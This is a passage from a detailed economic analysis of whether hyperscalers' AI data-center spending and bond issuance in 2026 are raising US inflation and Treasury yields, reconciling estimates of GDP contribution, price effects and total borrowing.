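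Company bonds may also move Treasury yields by more than the table suggests, because many have very long maturities. About three-quarters of the effect that Plante and colleagues measure comes through the term premium, which depends on how much long-term risk investors must carry. Srini Ramaswamy, an economist at the Dallas Fed, estimates that AI-related issuance supplies roughly 15% as much duration as all Treasury issuance, according to *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. He says some companies also issue shorter or floating-rate debt and then lock in a long-term fixed rate with swaps, contracts that exchange one kind of interest payment for another. In the fourth quarter, these swaps affected the market about as much as an extra $50 billion of 10-year bonds would have. The hyperscalers' $223 billion of debt would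 raise Treasury yields by 3 to 7 basis points if it carried twice the duration of average federal debt and the effect grew in proportion.

Other differences would make the effect smaller. Many investors hold Treasuries because they are safe and easy to sell, and they won't readily swap them for a technology company's debt, so part of the pressure falls on the companies' own spreads. Government debt can also raise yields by making investors worry about future inflation or taxes, but Meta's debt doesn't raise those worries. In standard theory, public borrowing raises long-run interest rates partly by leaving less money for private capital, which makes capital scarcer and raises its return. Hyperscalers borrow to build private capital, so this part of the effect should not apply once the data centers are running. These adjustments don't support a precise estimate, but a rise of single-digit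 basis points looks reasonable for one-time borrowing of $223 billion, and a few tens of basis points for sustained borrowing.

### Models of AI and inflation

Before the borrowing began, economists had already modeled how AI might affect prices. Aldasoro and several co-authors published an early model at the BIS in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024). They treat AI as a permanent rise in productivity that is larger in some industries than in others. If nobody expects the gains, companies can suddenly produce more at lower cost, and inflation falls at first. Later, people notice they are richer and spend more, which brings moderate inflation. If everybody expects the gains, they start spending before the extra output exists, and inflation rises immediately.

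This model supports Wood's conclusion better than it supports his reasoning. Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im (2026) note in *From AI productivity to disinflation*, a State Street paper, that when people in the model anticipate productivity gains from AI, companies postpone investment. The early inflation comes from households spending future raises before they receive them, whereas Wood attributes inflation to an investment boom.

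McKay and his colleague Cristina Arellano doubt that households behave this way. McKay thinks few people who hear that AI will make the economy richer conclude that they personally will be richer. Americans don't seem to be saving more out of fear for their jobs either, since the saving rate is close to historic lows. Expected AI profits may instead raise spending through the stock market, because shareholders can spend their gains without having any view on AI.

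Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan carried the idea further in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026). In their model, households and companies learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. Consumption rises, companies invest modestly more, and inflation goes up although nothing has yet become more productive. What happens next depends on the Fed and on whether the news was true:

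- If the Fed raises rates at first and the gains arrive, inflation falls back toward 2% and the Fed can cut.
- If it holds rates steady throughout, the early jump in inflation is much larger. Inflation also stays too high after the gains arrive, because higher productivity raises the neutral rate and leaves the unchanged policy rate even further below it.
- If the gains never arrive, output and investment growth drop sharply but inflation stays high, and the Fed keeps its rate above normal while the economy stagnates.

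The last outcome is a problem for Wood's argument, since he expects a bust to leave the Fed unable to raise rates. It would hurt long-term Treasuries, as he says, but it would also remove the falling rates that are supposed to help gold. I would not give it too much weight, though, because the bust in the model is a disappointment about productivity, while Wood's also involves lenders refusing to finance the hyperscalers. A credit crisis could reduce demand much more.

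Expected growth can move interest rates further than the bonds themselves. In a standard formula that Thiagarajan and colleagues use, the long-run neutral rate is

r* = ρ + θg

where ρ measures how impatient people are to consume, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. Economists usually put θ between 1 and 2. If AI permanently raised growth by half a percentage point, the neutral rate would therefore rise by 0.5 to 1 points, or 50 to 100 basis points. This is many times what the table gives for $500 billion of bonds. A rise in real yields could thus come from optimism about AI even if the supply of AI bonds had no effect at all. Lenzu adds that if AI raises output once and growth then returns to its old rate, the neutral rate rises only temporarily.

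The neutral rate could also fall. The BIS modeled a future in which AI replaces so many workers that companies run short of customers. The rate rises at first, then drops below where it started, and inflation pressure follows the same path. A Pimco commentary that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in July offers some market evidence for lower rates. Pimco, a large bond manager, looked at the 43 days since January 2023 on which leading companies released important AI models. Long-term real rates, five to ten years ahead, fell by a total of about 100 basis points on those days, although they rose by about 100 over the whole period. Pimco suggests that investors expect anxious workers to save more and faster growth to improve the government's finances.

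That is a little over 2 basis points per release, a move that other news on the same day could easily produce. The result also doesn't test the funding channel, because investors learn little from a new model about how many bonds a company will sell next month. But it does make it harder to argue that AI optimism has been pushing yields up.

By July 2026 the BIS economists thought AI could raise inflation before lowering it. Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that its effects on demand were already large and visible, while those on supply remained uncertain. They described the inflationary effect so far as modest. Abo-Zaid (2026) used an index built from patents, investment and data center activity to estimate that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025, and more toward the end. Most of that period came before the hyperscalers borrowed much, so the estimate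 cannot measure the effect of their bonds. It would also account for only a small part of the gap between recent core inflation of about 3% and the Fed's target.

### The case that AI will soon lower inflation

Richard Clarida, a former vice chairman of the Fed who now advises Pimco, expects the turn toward lower inflation much sooner. In June, Clarida, Balls and Ivascyn (2026) wrote in *Rupture and Resilience* that the productivity payoff could come sooner, and lower inflation more, than many investors expected. They also expected $7.6 trillion of additional AI infrastructure spending worldwide over five years, so their forecast did not assume that the boom would fade.

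Clarida (2026), in *The Key Inflation Signal for Investors*, bases his argument on unit labor costs, meaning what companies pay workers for each unit of output. If pay rises 3.5% and each worker produces 2% more, unit labor costs rise only about 1.5%. Labor accounts for about 60% of the value that US companies outside finance add to the inputs they buy, he notes, and he finds that every long rise or fall in postwar US inflation came with a similar move in unit labor costs. These costs had risen by only 1.5% in the latest year. Wage growth had slowed and underlying productivity was growing at its fastest pace in more than a decade, and he expected AI to raise it further.

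Clarida accepts part of Wood's case. He lists chip and electricity prices, which the hyperscalers' investment has pushed up, among the reasons inflation was still above 2%. But he doubts that such increases can continue for years if labor costs are growing slowly. Wood also expects AI to lower costs eventually, so they disagree mostly about timing.

Clarida's own figures show that unit labor costs rose by an average of 2% a year over the past four years, while core prices rose by 3.4%. Companies were paying more for other things, such as tariffs, or keeping wider profit margins, or both. Thiagarajan and colleagues argue that companies pass lower costs on to customers only when competition forces them to. They cite an estimate that the average American company's markup over the cost of producing one more unit rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. If AI mainly helps companies with little competition,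 it may raise profits and share prices before it lowers inflation.

The productivity boom is also in some doubt. In early 2026, Musalem's staff put the chance that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth at 25%. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan reported that total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses workers and equipment together, had grown by only 0.32% in the year to the end of 2025. Clarida's productivity figures measure output relative to labor, which can rise simply because companies give their workers more equipment. That still lowers unit labor costs, but companies have to pay for the equipment.

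Kevin Warsh held a view close to Clarida's before he became Fed chairman. In December 2025 he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes," according to GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026). But in a survey of 45 academic economists by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago, 58% thought the AI boom would change PCE inflation by 0.2 points or less. Warsh's vote to raise rates in September suggests that he, too, was unwilling to wait for the productivity gains.

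Optimists often point to the late 1990s, when computers raised productivity and inflation fell while the Fed under Alan Greenspan declined to raise rates. Musalem points out that the Fed was already keeping its rate above 5%, more than 3 percentage points above inflation, and that shrinking deficits and cheap imports also held prices down. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, the Fed's rate was about equal to PCE inflation, and the deficit was large.

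## Growth and price statistics on AI spending

Wood's main statistic on the physical boom is that AI capex supplied about 48% of real US growth over the four quarters to mid-2026. It does not follow that the economy would have grown only half as fast without AI, mainly because most of the equipment is imported.

### From 48% to percentage points

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up spending by households, companies and governments, then add exports and subtract imports. They subtract imports because the spending figures already include foreign goods. When Microsoft buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, imports rise by $1 million, and US GDP stays the same.

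A component's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP at the start multiplied by its real growth rate. Suppose GDP is $1,000 and AI investment is $40. If AI investment grows by 25%, to $50, it contributes

($40/$1,000) × 25% = 1 percentage point.

But if $7.50 of the extra $10 bought foreign equipment, imports contribute −0.75 points, and domestic production has risen by only 0.25 points.

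The actual figures happen to be close to these. Real GDP grew 2.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, according to Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, so Wood's share comes to

0.48 × 2.1 ≈ 1.0 percentage point.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, assumes that 75% of the extra spending on data centers goes to imports. Removing that share leaves

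1.0 × 0.25 ≈ 0.25 percentage points,

or about 12% of growth.

This matters only if Wood did not subtract imports, and he very probably didn't. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, calculated technology investment's share of growth several ways for the Dutch bank ING, using the same quarter as Wood. His broadest definition of technology investment gave 50%, and a narrower one, limited to computers and software, gave 44%. Neither figure subtracts imports, and Wood's 48% lies between them. After subtracting net imports of computers and chips, Knightley got 36%.

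Jefferies earlier compared $193 billion of AI capex growth with a $438 billion rise in real GDP over the first three quarters of 2025, according to Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock*. The first figure is 44% of the second. Dividing inflation-adjusted dollars like this can mislead when some prices move much faster than others. In *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026), on his blog Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn gives the example of import prices for computers, which had risen about 15% faster than software prices in a year.

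Knightley's 36% is still 0.76 percentage points of growth, three times the result of applying Furman's import share. His figure is higher partly because he includes software, much of which American companies write themselves, so 75% is too high an import share for his total. He also adjusts the import bill with a price index for electronic components, which have become much more expensive, and this reduces the growth in import volumes that he has to subtract. He suspects his total includes some ordinary office computers and software, and settles on about a third of growth.

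The result also swings from quarter to quarter. The table shows annualized estimates from *The AI Buildout and the Economy* by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), three economists at the Federal Reserve Board. Axios reported the estimates in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

| Contribution to growth, percentage points | AI investment | Net imports of computers and parts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
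| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

Chinn found that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted (Econbrowser, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, 2026). His figures leave out data center construction, which would add a little. Wood's figure for AI's share of growth rose at the same time. In November he put it at about 67% for the four quarters to September, EconoTimes reported. Data for a single quarter can't refute a figure for a whole year, but AI's share of growth can evidently rise while its net contribution to US output is close to zero.

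Estimates for all of 2025 vary less. Pimco puts AI's contribution to growth at roughly 0.5 percentage points. Morningstar, as cited by Marcuard Family Office, puts it at 0.4 to 0.6 points out of 2% growth.

### What if the boom had not happened?

Even with imports removed, a contribution to growth doesn't measure how much smaller the economy would have been without AI. Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he added that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom. Other industries would then have grown faster, perhaps making up about half of what AI had added.

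In his November 2026 essay, he takes spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction, and counts only the part above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. His 75% import share is an average of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. He then runs the extra spending through FRB/US, a 284-equation model that the Fed's staff have used since 1996, and lets the model's central bank raise interest rates as demand strengthens. GDP is about 0.3% higher than in a simulation without the boom, and unemployment is about 0.1 percentage points lower.

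Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer, since a quarter of 1.3% is 0.33%. So in the simulation, the extra spending by people who earn more must roughly cancel out the restraint from higher interest rates.

Wood's 48% and Furman's 0.3% are compatible. Wood's figure is a share of one year's growth, without subtracting imports or allowing for what else might have grown. Furman's is the total gain in the size of the economy over a little more than two years, after subtracting imports and accounting for the Fed's response. That gain is still small, since an economy growing 2% a year adds 0.3% in about two months.

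Other investment has shrunk, as one would expect if AI were using up capital and workers. Outside computers, communications equipment and data centers, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Furman finds that, adjusted for construction costs, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% in a year, and factory construction fell 22%. But Knightley attributes weak homebuilding to high mortgage rates and earlier house-price increases, and much of the drop in technology construction to the end of federal chip subsidies.

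Furman finds that the stock market boom roughly doubles the effect, to 0.6% of GDP. Knightley reaches a similar conclusion using a more cautious assumption, that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth instead of the 3 cents in McKay's rule of thumb. That gives about $144 billion of consumption a year, or 0.44% of GDP. So rising share prices may have added as much to demand for American goods and services as the data centers did.

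A small effect on GDP doesn't rule out a larger effect on some prices. Furman's model describes the whole economy, and a shortage of one kind of chip could raise laptop prices without changing GDP much.

### Where the demand falls

Because so much AI spending goes to imports, its net contribution to GDP is a better guide than total spending to the pressure on American wages and rents. Total spending is more useful for judging pressure on chip prices, because American orders strain a South Korean memory factory with no spare capacity however American statistics classify its output.

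Pimco calculates that annual imports of servers and chips have risen by $180 billion since 2023, while spending on data center buildings has risen by about $16 billion. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, cited by Axios. Most of the demand therefore goes to factories in Asia. The consultancy Capital Economics expects an AI bust to hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)).

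Imports reduce some of the strain on American workers and factories, but they don't protect consumers from higher prices. Memory chips trade on a world market, so laptop makers have to bid against data centers for them. By contrast, builders have to find nearly all their electricity and construction labor near the site.

### Memory, computers and software

Some memory prices have risen more than tenfold since early 2025, according to a July analysis by Goldman Sachs economist Megan Peters, which Yang Chen summarized on Wallstreetcn (杨, in *AI加剧美国通胀？*). Households mostly buy memory chips inside computers, phones, game consoles and cars, and Apple, Microsoft and Dell had recently announced price increases of up to 25%.

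These increases now appear in consumer prices. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the CPI for computers and related equipment rose 8.6% and the CPI for computer software and accessories rose more than 20%, according to *U.S. Inflation* by Feltmate and Kim (2026), economists at the Canadian bank TD. The twelve-month rise in software and accessories had already reached a record 17% in June, according to Hoenig's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (2026). In October computer prices were still climbing, up nearly 6% over three months (an annualized rate of 25%), and smartphone prices had a record increase (EconoTimes, *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace*, 2026).

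But these items are a tiny part of the CPI. The table uses December 2024 weights from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column multiplies each item's weight by its price rise.

| Item | Price rise, December to July | Weight in the CPI | Effect on the whole CPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers, peripherals and smart home assistants | 8.6% | 0.262% | 0.023 points |
| Computer software and accessories | just over 20% | 0.027% | 0.005 points |

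Together they added about 0.03 percentage points. Telephone hardware has a weight of 0.421%, so even a 10% jump in phone prices would add only 0.04 points. Energy accounted for 1.1 points of July's CPI inflation in Feltmate and Kim's breakdown.

Computers, software and accessories make up 1.6% of the PCE index, the Fed's preferred measure, but just 0.34% of the CPI, according to Feltmate and Kim's more recent weights. Weights differ between the indexes partly because the CPI takes them from a survey of households, while the PCE index relies largely on the sales businesses report. This difference in weights probably explains some of July's gap between core CPI and core PCE inflation. Pimco also attributes a meaningful part of that gap to technology prices.

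Tariffs can't explain much of the rise in computer prices. According to the Cato Institute, AI-related inputs enter the country almost tariff-free, largely because of an exemption President Trump granted in 2025. Scarcity started the increase, but retailers may have added to it. Feltmate and Kim report that retail margins on computer-related goods jumped 14% in July, about as much as import prices had risen since January. If a shop used to buy a laptop for $800 and sell it for $1,000, a 14% rise in both its cost and its margin would add $140 to the price, of which the shop would keep $28.

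Software is a less convincing case for Wood's resource channel. Microsoft raised the monthly price of its personal Microsoft 365 plan by 30% in January 2025, Adobe raised one of its photography plans by 50% soon afterward, and Intuit raised QuickBooks by 45% that August, according to Fortune (2026). The companies were charging for AI features they had added. Goldman pointed out that official statistics make no adjustment for these features, so the whole increase counts as inflation even if some customers think the product has improved. The increases reflect software companies' pricing power more than a shortage of chips or electricians. Microsoft's increase also came too early to explain why software inflation accelerated in 2026. Goldman links that acceleration to memory, because the software category also includes accessories whose prices closely follow memory prices.

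Chip supplies may stay tight for years. Micron's planned factory in New York State, which will be the largest memory plant in US history, isn't due to start production until 2030. General Motors' finance chief has warned that tight supplies are raising the cost of building vehicles. But Feltmate and Kim saw no sign by July that the price pressure had spread much beyond electronics and software, and they assumed it would fade by the end of 2027.

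### Electricity, equipment and construction wages

Electricity affects more household budgets than memory does. It makes up about 2.5% of the CPI. Its price rose 0.9% in October 2026, the largest monthly increase in six months, which added about 0.02 percentage points to that month's inflation of 0.4%. Most October categories have no twelve-month comparison because of a gap in data collection in 2025 (EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026)).

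Data centers use about 6% of US electricity, according to Goldman, and their demand was adding about 0.08 percentage points to core PCE inflation in July by raising power prices. Core inflation excludes household electricity bills, so the figure presumably reflects businesses passing on their own power costs, unless it actually refers to overall inflation.

Goldman finds a much larger effect in some states served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. PJM's territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. When new demand arrives faster than new power plants, the wholesale price rises for every customer in the area. Local utilities may also spread the cost of new lines and substations across all bills.

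The effect of data centers on electricity bills is hard to separate from other charges. Utilities also charge for natural gas, storm repairs and the replacement of old lines, and regulators often approve increases long after the costs arise. Comparing states with many data centers to states with few would help only if the states were otherwise similar, but they use different fuels and rules for setting prices. It is therefore reasonable to attribute part of the increase in PJM to data centers, but not to attribute the whole national rise in electricity prices to AI.

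Transformers and electricians' wages have no separate weight in the CPI, but they affect consumer prices indirectly, through power bills and the cost of buildings. Utilities recover the price of a transformer over decades, so even a severe shortage of grid equipment, which the BIS lists among the bottlenecks, would raise bills slowly.

The evidence for a general rise in construction wages looks weak. Knightley finds that spending is growing only on data centers and power generation, and workers from canceled factories and warehouses should be available to build them. The wider labor market was also weak, with employers adding an average of about 44,300 jobs a month in the six months to July and cutting about 23,000 in July itself, according to Li. Licensed electricians near a large site may still be able to demand much higher pay, but an increase confined to them would have very little effect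 on the CPI, even if it added substantially to a data center developer's costs.

### Estimates of the total effect

Several economists have tried to estimate the combined effect. Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Fed conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effects on chip and software prices were large enough to raise headline inflation. The table gives estimates of how large the effect was.

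| Source | AI's effect on US core PCE inflation | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minneapolis Fed, July data | About 0.4 points over twelve months | Video and information-processing equipment |
| Goldman Sachs, July | More than 0.2 points over twelve months, reaching 0.5 by year-end | Memory, software and electricity |
| TD, first half of 2026 | 0.8 points annualized in the first quarter, 0.7 in the second | Consumer electronics and software |

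The Minneapolis Fed's method is the easiest to check. Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, start with a category that makes up 2.4% of core PCE. Its prices rose 12.2% in the year to July, whereas from 2015 to 2019 they had fallen by 6.5% a year. The contribution is

2.4% × (12.2 + 6.5) ≈ 0.45 percentage points,

which they report as 0.4. About 0.29 points of this come from prices actually rising, and the other 0.16 from the disappearance of the usual decline. Including the decline is fair, since cheaper electronics used to offset inflation elsewhere. The method does attribute the whole change to AI, though, including retailers' margins and any price increases that would have happened anyway.

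TD's estimates are about twice the Minneapolis figure mostly because they are annualized, meaning they show what would happen if a quarter's pace lasted a full year. An annualized contribution of 0.8 points adds 0.2 points in the quarter itself, and 0.7 adds a little less. Over the half-year, the two quarterly contributions total just under 0.4 points, close to the Minneapolis figure.

All three estimates predate the September revision of PCE prices, which covered software and lowered July's core inflation by 0.3 points. The revision could remove a good part of the measured AI effect. The Minneapolis method would give only about 0.15 points if software accounted for the entire revision, and still about 0.45 if it accounted for none. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) had expected the changes to lower annual inflation by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

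I therefore estimate the effect on core PCE inflation at between 0.15 and 0.45 percentage points in July, and somewhat more by October because computer prices were still rising quickly. That is probably less than half the gap between core inflation and the Fed's 2% target.

Forecasts for other countries suggest another reason for caution about the American estimates. Goldman expects software and accessories, the category closest to memory prices, to add about 0.36 points to US core PCE inflation at their peak in November. In the euro area, Britain, Canada and other rich economies, it expects the categories that memory affects directly to add between 0.01 and 0.09 points, and about 0.05 on average. People there buy the same laptops, and the American number is larger mainly because the PCE index gives this spending much more weight. Goldman's forecast of a 30% peak increase in the category's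 prices implies a PCE weight of about 1.2%, against 0.027% in the CPI.

Wood's claim that AI is inflationary therefore fits the PCE index better than it fits the prices most households pay. This difference should not reassure bondholders much, because the Fed considers that index when it sets interest rates.

### Tariffs, oil and services

In the same Minneapolis Fed article, Mehrotra and Waugh calculated how much prices in each category of goods would rise if importers passed on their tariffs in full, then compared this with the actual increases. At the end of 2025 they found almost no relationship. By July, prices of heavily tariffed goods such as clothing were rising noticeably faster, and they estimated that tariffs were adding 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to core inflation. They left electronics out of this calculation, so the AI and tariff estimates don't count the same price increases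 twice.

Feltmate and Kim, by contrast, think the effect of tariffs peaked in late 2025. They find that price increases for furniture, appliances and clothing slowed or reversed in the three months to July. The disagreement is partly about timing, because a twelve-month rate can stay high after monthly increases have slowed. On either view, the effects of tariffs and AI look similar in size.

Oil is a much larger cause of overall inflation and, so far, a minor cause of core inflation. Outside fuel, Feltmate and Kim found a notable effect only in airfares, which had risen 7% to 11% since February, and the World Cup may have caused some of the rise.

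Services account for much of the rest. According to Li, core services other than housing contributed 2.0 points to July's PCE inflation before the revision, compared with 1.1 points before the pandemic. This 0.9-point increase is at least twice any of the twelve-month estimates for AI in July. Expensive memory has little effect on the price of services such as haircuts and hospital stays. But AI may have raised some service prices through the stock market, because wealthier shareholders spend more and investment managers charge a percentage of the assets they manage. The sums in the table don't include this effect.

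A full economic model can include such indirect effects. *Relatively Untariffed AI Inputs Saved US Economy from Tariff Drag* (Heidelberger, 2026) quotes a paper in which four Fed economists estimated that tariffs alone would have cut GDP by about 0.7% and raised inflation by 0.7 percentage points. The investment boom offset the damage to growth while "adding modestly to the increase in prices." Their model treats the boom as a general surge in companies' willingness to invest, so it can't completely isolate AI, but like the simpler calculations, it shows a real but limited effect.

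Some early evidence also suggests that using AI lowers prices. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that industries that use more AI charge their customers less, partly because they spend less on labor and materials. This is a correlation, and it may instead arise because industries with slow-growing prices adopted AI sooner. The finding is compatible with the evidence on memory, which concerns building AI rather than using it.

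The evidence that AI is raising prices is strongest for memory and computers. Their prices had fallen for years, then suddenly rose after a surge in data center orders, and tariffs barely apply to them. The evidence is weaker for electricity and weakest for inflation as a whole, where the effects of AI overlap with those of a war, tariffs and a crackdown on immigration. Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* (2026) compares this to the dotcom years, when the internet spread as trade globalized and economists struggled to separate their effects on prices.

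Price data can't show how much of AI's effect on inflation is due to the bonds. Lynam estimates that bonds pay for about a third of capex. As a rough estimate, if the hyperscalers would have built a third less without them and prices respond in proportion, borrowing would account for a third of AI's effect, or 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points of core PCE inflation in July. The share could be higher in a market as tight as memory, where losing a third of data center orders might end the shortage, or lower if the companies would have found the money elsewhere.

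## How much technology companies have borrowed

Wood's figure of $223 billion is accurate as a count of the bonds hyperscalers had sold worldwide by early September. By late November the total was probably close to $300 billion. Published figures for 2026 range from $132 billion to more than $680 billion because analysts disagree about which companies and which kinds of debt to count.

### Checking the $223 billion

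In early August Lynam of Goldman Sachs said the hyperscalers had issued $194 billion of debt worldwide so far in 2026. Prior (2026), in *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels*, gave the same figure on 7 August and named the borrowers as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Alphabet was then preparing to sell another $25 billion. It raised $29 billion over the whole of August, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* (2026). Adding this to Lynam's total gives exactly Wood's figure:

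$194 billion + $29 billion = $223 billion

The financial data company LSEG counted almost $220 billion by mid-August, according to the Reuters figures in Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months* (2026). Lynam's $194 billion plus Alphabet's planned $25 billion comes to $219 billion. All three figures may well come from the same running count, and if they do, their agreement is weaker evidence that the total is right.

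Reuters attributed LSEG's total and the $108 billion for 2025 to Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone, but the $108 billion more likely covers all five hyperscalers. Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* reports that the fund manager Vanguard counts $93.3 billion of bonds from the five in 2025. Vanguard compares this with the supply of bonds in the US market, so it probably leaves out bonds in euros and other currencies. About $15 billion of bonds in those currencies would bring the five companies to $108 billion. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone would have needed to sell more than that, to make up for whatever Oracle and Microsoft contributed to Vanguard's count. Lynam also uses $108 billion for the hyperscalers as a group.

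Moody's Analytics found that technology companies of all kinds sold $108.7 billion of bonds in the fourth quarter of 2025 and nearly $300 billion over the whole year, according to Fortune's *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*.

The comparison with 2025 also doesn't show how much borrowing sped up during that year. S&P Global, whose count includes related companies such as Nvidia, reported $225 billion by late July 2026, a rise of 973.7%, Ma wrote. That implies only about $21 billion in the first half of 2025, so most of that year's $108 billion must have come in the second half, at $14 billion a month or more. Wood's $28 billion a month is triple the 2025 average but only about double the second-half pace.

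Hyperscalers sold between $42 billion and $50 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2022, according to Vanguard, but only $17 billion in 2023 and $20 billion in 2024. Comparisons that start in 2024 make the boom look more sudden than it was.

Bank of America's total for 2026 is the hardest to reconcile. *美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆* (Bu 卜, 2026) puts it at only $182 billion on 29 October, less than Goldman had counted almost three months earlier. The bank's figure for 2024, $17 billion, is close to Vanguard's, so its count may also leave out most bonds in other currencies. At the other extreme, *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan put the total at roughly $320 billion in early September. He included Nvidia, as well as special purpose vehicles (separate companies set up to own a project and borrow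 against it) where a hyperscaler's lease ultimately backs the debt.

The table also includes a count by Tianfeng Securities, a Chinese broker, from 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026).

| Count | Borrowers | Debt and currencies | Up to | 2026 total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanguard | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Bonds, probably in dollars only | 31 July | $132 billion |
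| S&P Global | Hyperscalers and related companies, including Nvidia | Bonds | Late July | $225 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | Debt worldwide, including other currencies | Early August | $194 billion |
| LSEG | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, probably also Oracle | Bonds | Mid-August | Almost $220 billion |
| Wood | Hyperscalers | Bonds | Early September | $223 billion |
| JPMorgan | Five hyperscalers and Nvidia | Debt, including special purpose vehicles | Early September | About $320 billion |
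| Tianfeng | Five cloud companies | Bonds | 8 October | $228.8 billion |
| Bank of America | Hyperscalers | Debt, perhaps mostly in dollars | 29 October | $182 billion |

If Tianfeng and Wood count the same things, the hyperscalers sold only about $6 billion of bonds in the five weeks after his letter. Then they came back in force. Between 29 October and 5 November, four companies raised $50 billion and another €15 billion, according to Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*. At $1.15 to the euro, this brings Tianfeng's count to

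$228.8 billion + $50 billion + $17 billion ≈ $296 billion.

In late November, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies. The lower figure matches the total before that week and the higher figure matches the total after it, so the higher figure is probably more current. It may somewhat overstate the amount raised through bonds, because the hyperscalers' fundraising plans that week also included shares. Even so, the companies have probably passed the $250 billion Lynam expected for the whole year.

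### Borrowing by the rest of the AI industry

Goldman counted nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt by early August. Hyperscalers' bonds made up $194 billion of that, or about 40%. Chip companies, data center developers and other businesses in the supply chain borrowed the rest. The Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability put debt tied to advanced computing at more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

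Even the Fed's total leaves out deals that a borrower negotiates privately with a few lenders. It does include bonds that companies sell only to large institutions under Rule 144A, without full public registration. Bloomberg's narrower count, covering hyperscalers and data center developers, was nearly $368 billion in late October, Wallstreetcn reported.

Depending on the source, AI borrowers account for anywhere from 11% to 31% of the bond market. These shares are more compatible than they seem:

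- Vanguard's 11% is the five hyperscalers' share of all US investment-grade bonds, meaning bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings.
- Ablon's 18%, on the Goldman podcast, is the share of investment-grade bonds from all AI-related companies.
- The Fed's 31% is the share of investment-grade bonds after excluding banks and other financial companies.

Financial companies sold about 38% of investment-grade bonds in 2025. If that share still holds, the Fed's 31% for nonfinancial companies is about 19% of the whole market (0.31 × 0.62), almost the same as Ablon's figure.

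Wood's argument about funding applies to everyone who borrows for AI, so the $223 billion total leaves out some of the relevant debt. The $680 billion total, however, overstates the competition for long-term money. Lynam says most of the AI industry's high-yield bonds, which come from borrowers with weaker credit, run for five years. They compete more with 5-year Treasury notes than with 30-year bonds.

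### Comparing AI bonds with Treasuries

Hyperscaler bonds of $223 billion equal 0.7% of the about $32 trillion of tradable Treasuries that investors hold. The bonds are almost as small relative to the well over $20 trillion of debt that the government sells each year, but most of those sales are short-term bills that mainly replace bills that have just matured. An investor who gets $1 million back from the Treasury and lends it again does not need to find new money.

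New federal borrowing is a better comparison for the $223 billion. A federal deficit of $1.9 trillion a year comes to nearly $1.3 trillion over eight months, and $223 billion is about 18% of that. The hyperscalers have few old bonds coming due, so nearly all their bond sales are new borrowing.

Some rankings exaggerate the companies' importance as borrowers compared with governments. Bloomberg ranked Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer in 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy but ahead of France and Britain. The United States is missing from the top of the list, although the Treasury offered $125 billion in one round of August sales, so the ranking presumably leaves out bonds sold at auction, which is how the US and many other governments do most of their borrowing.

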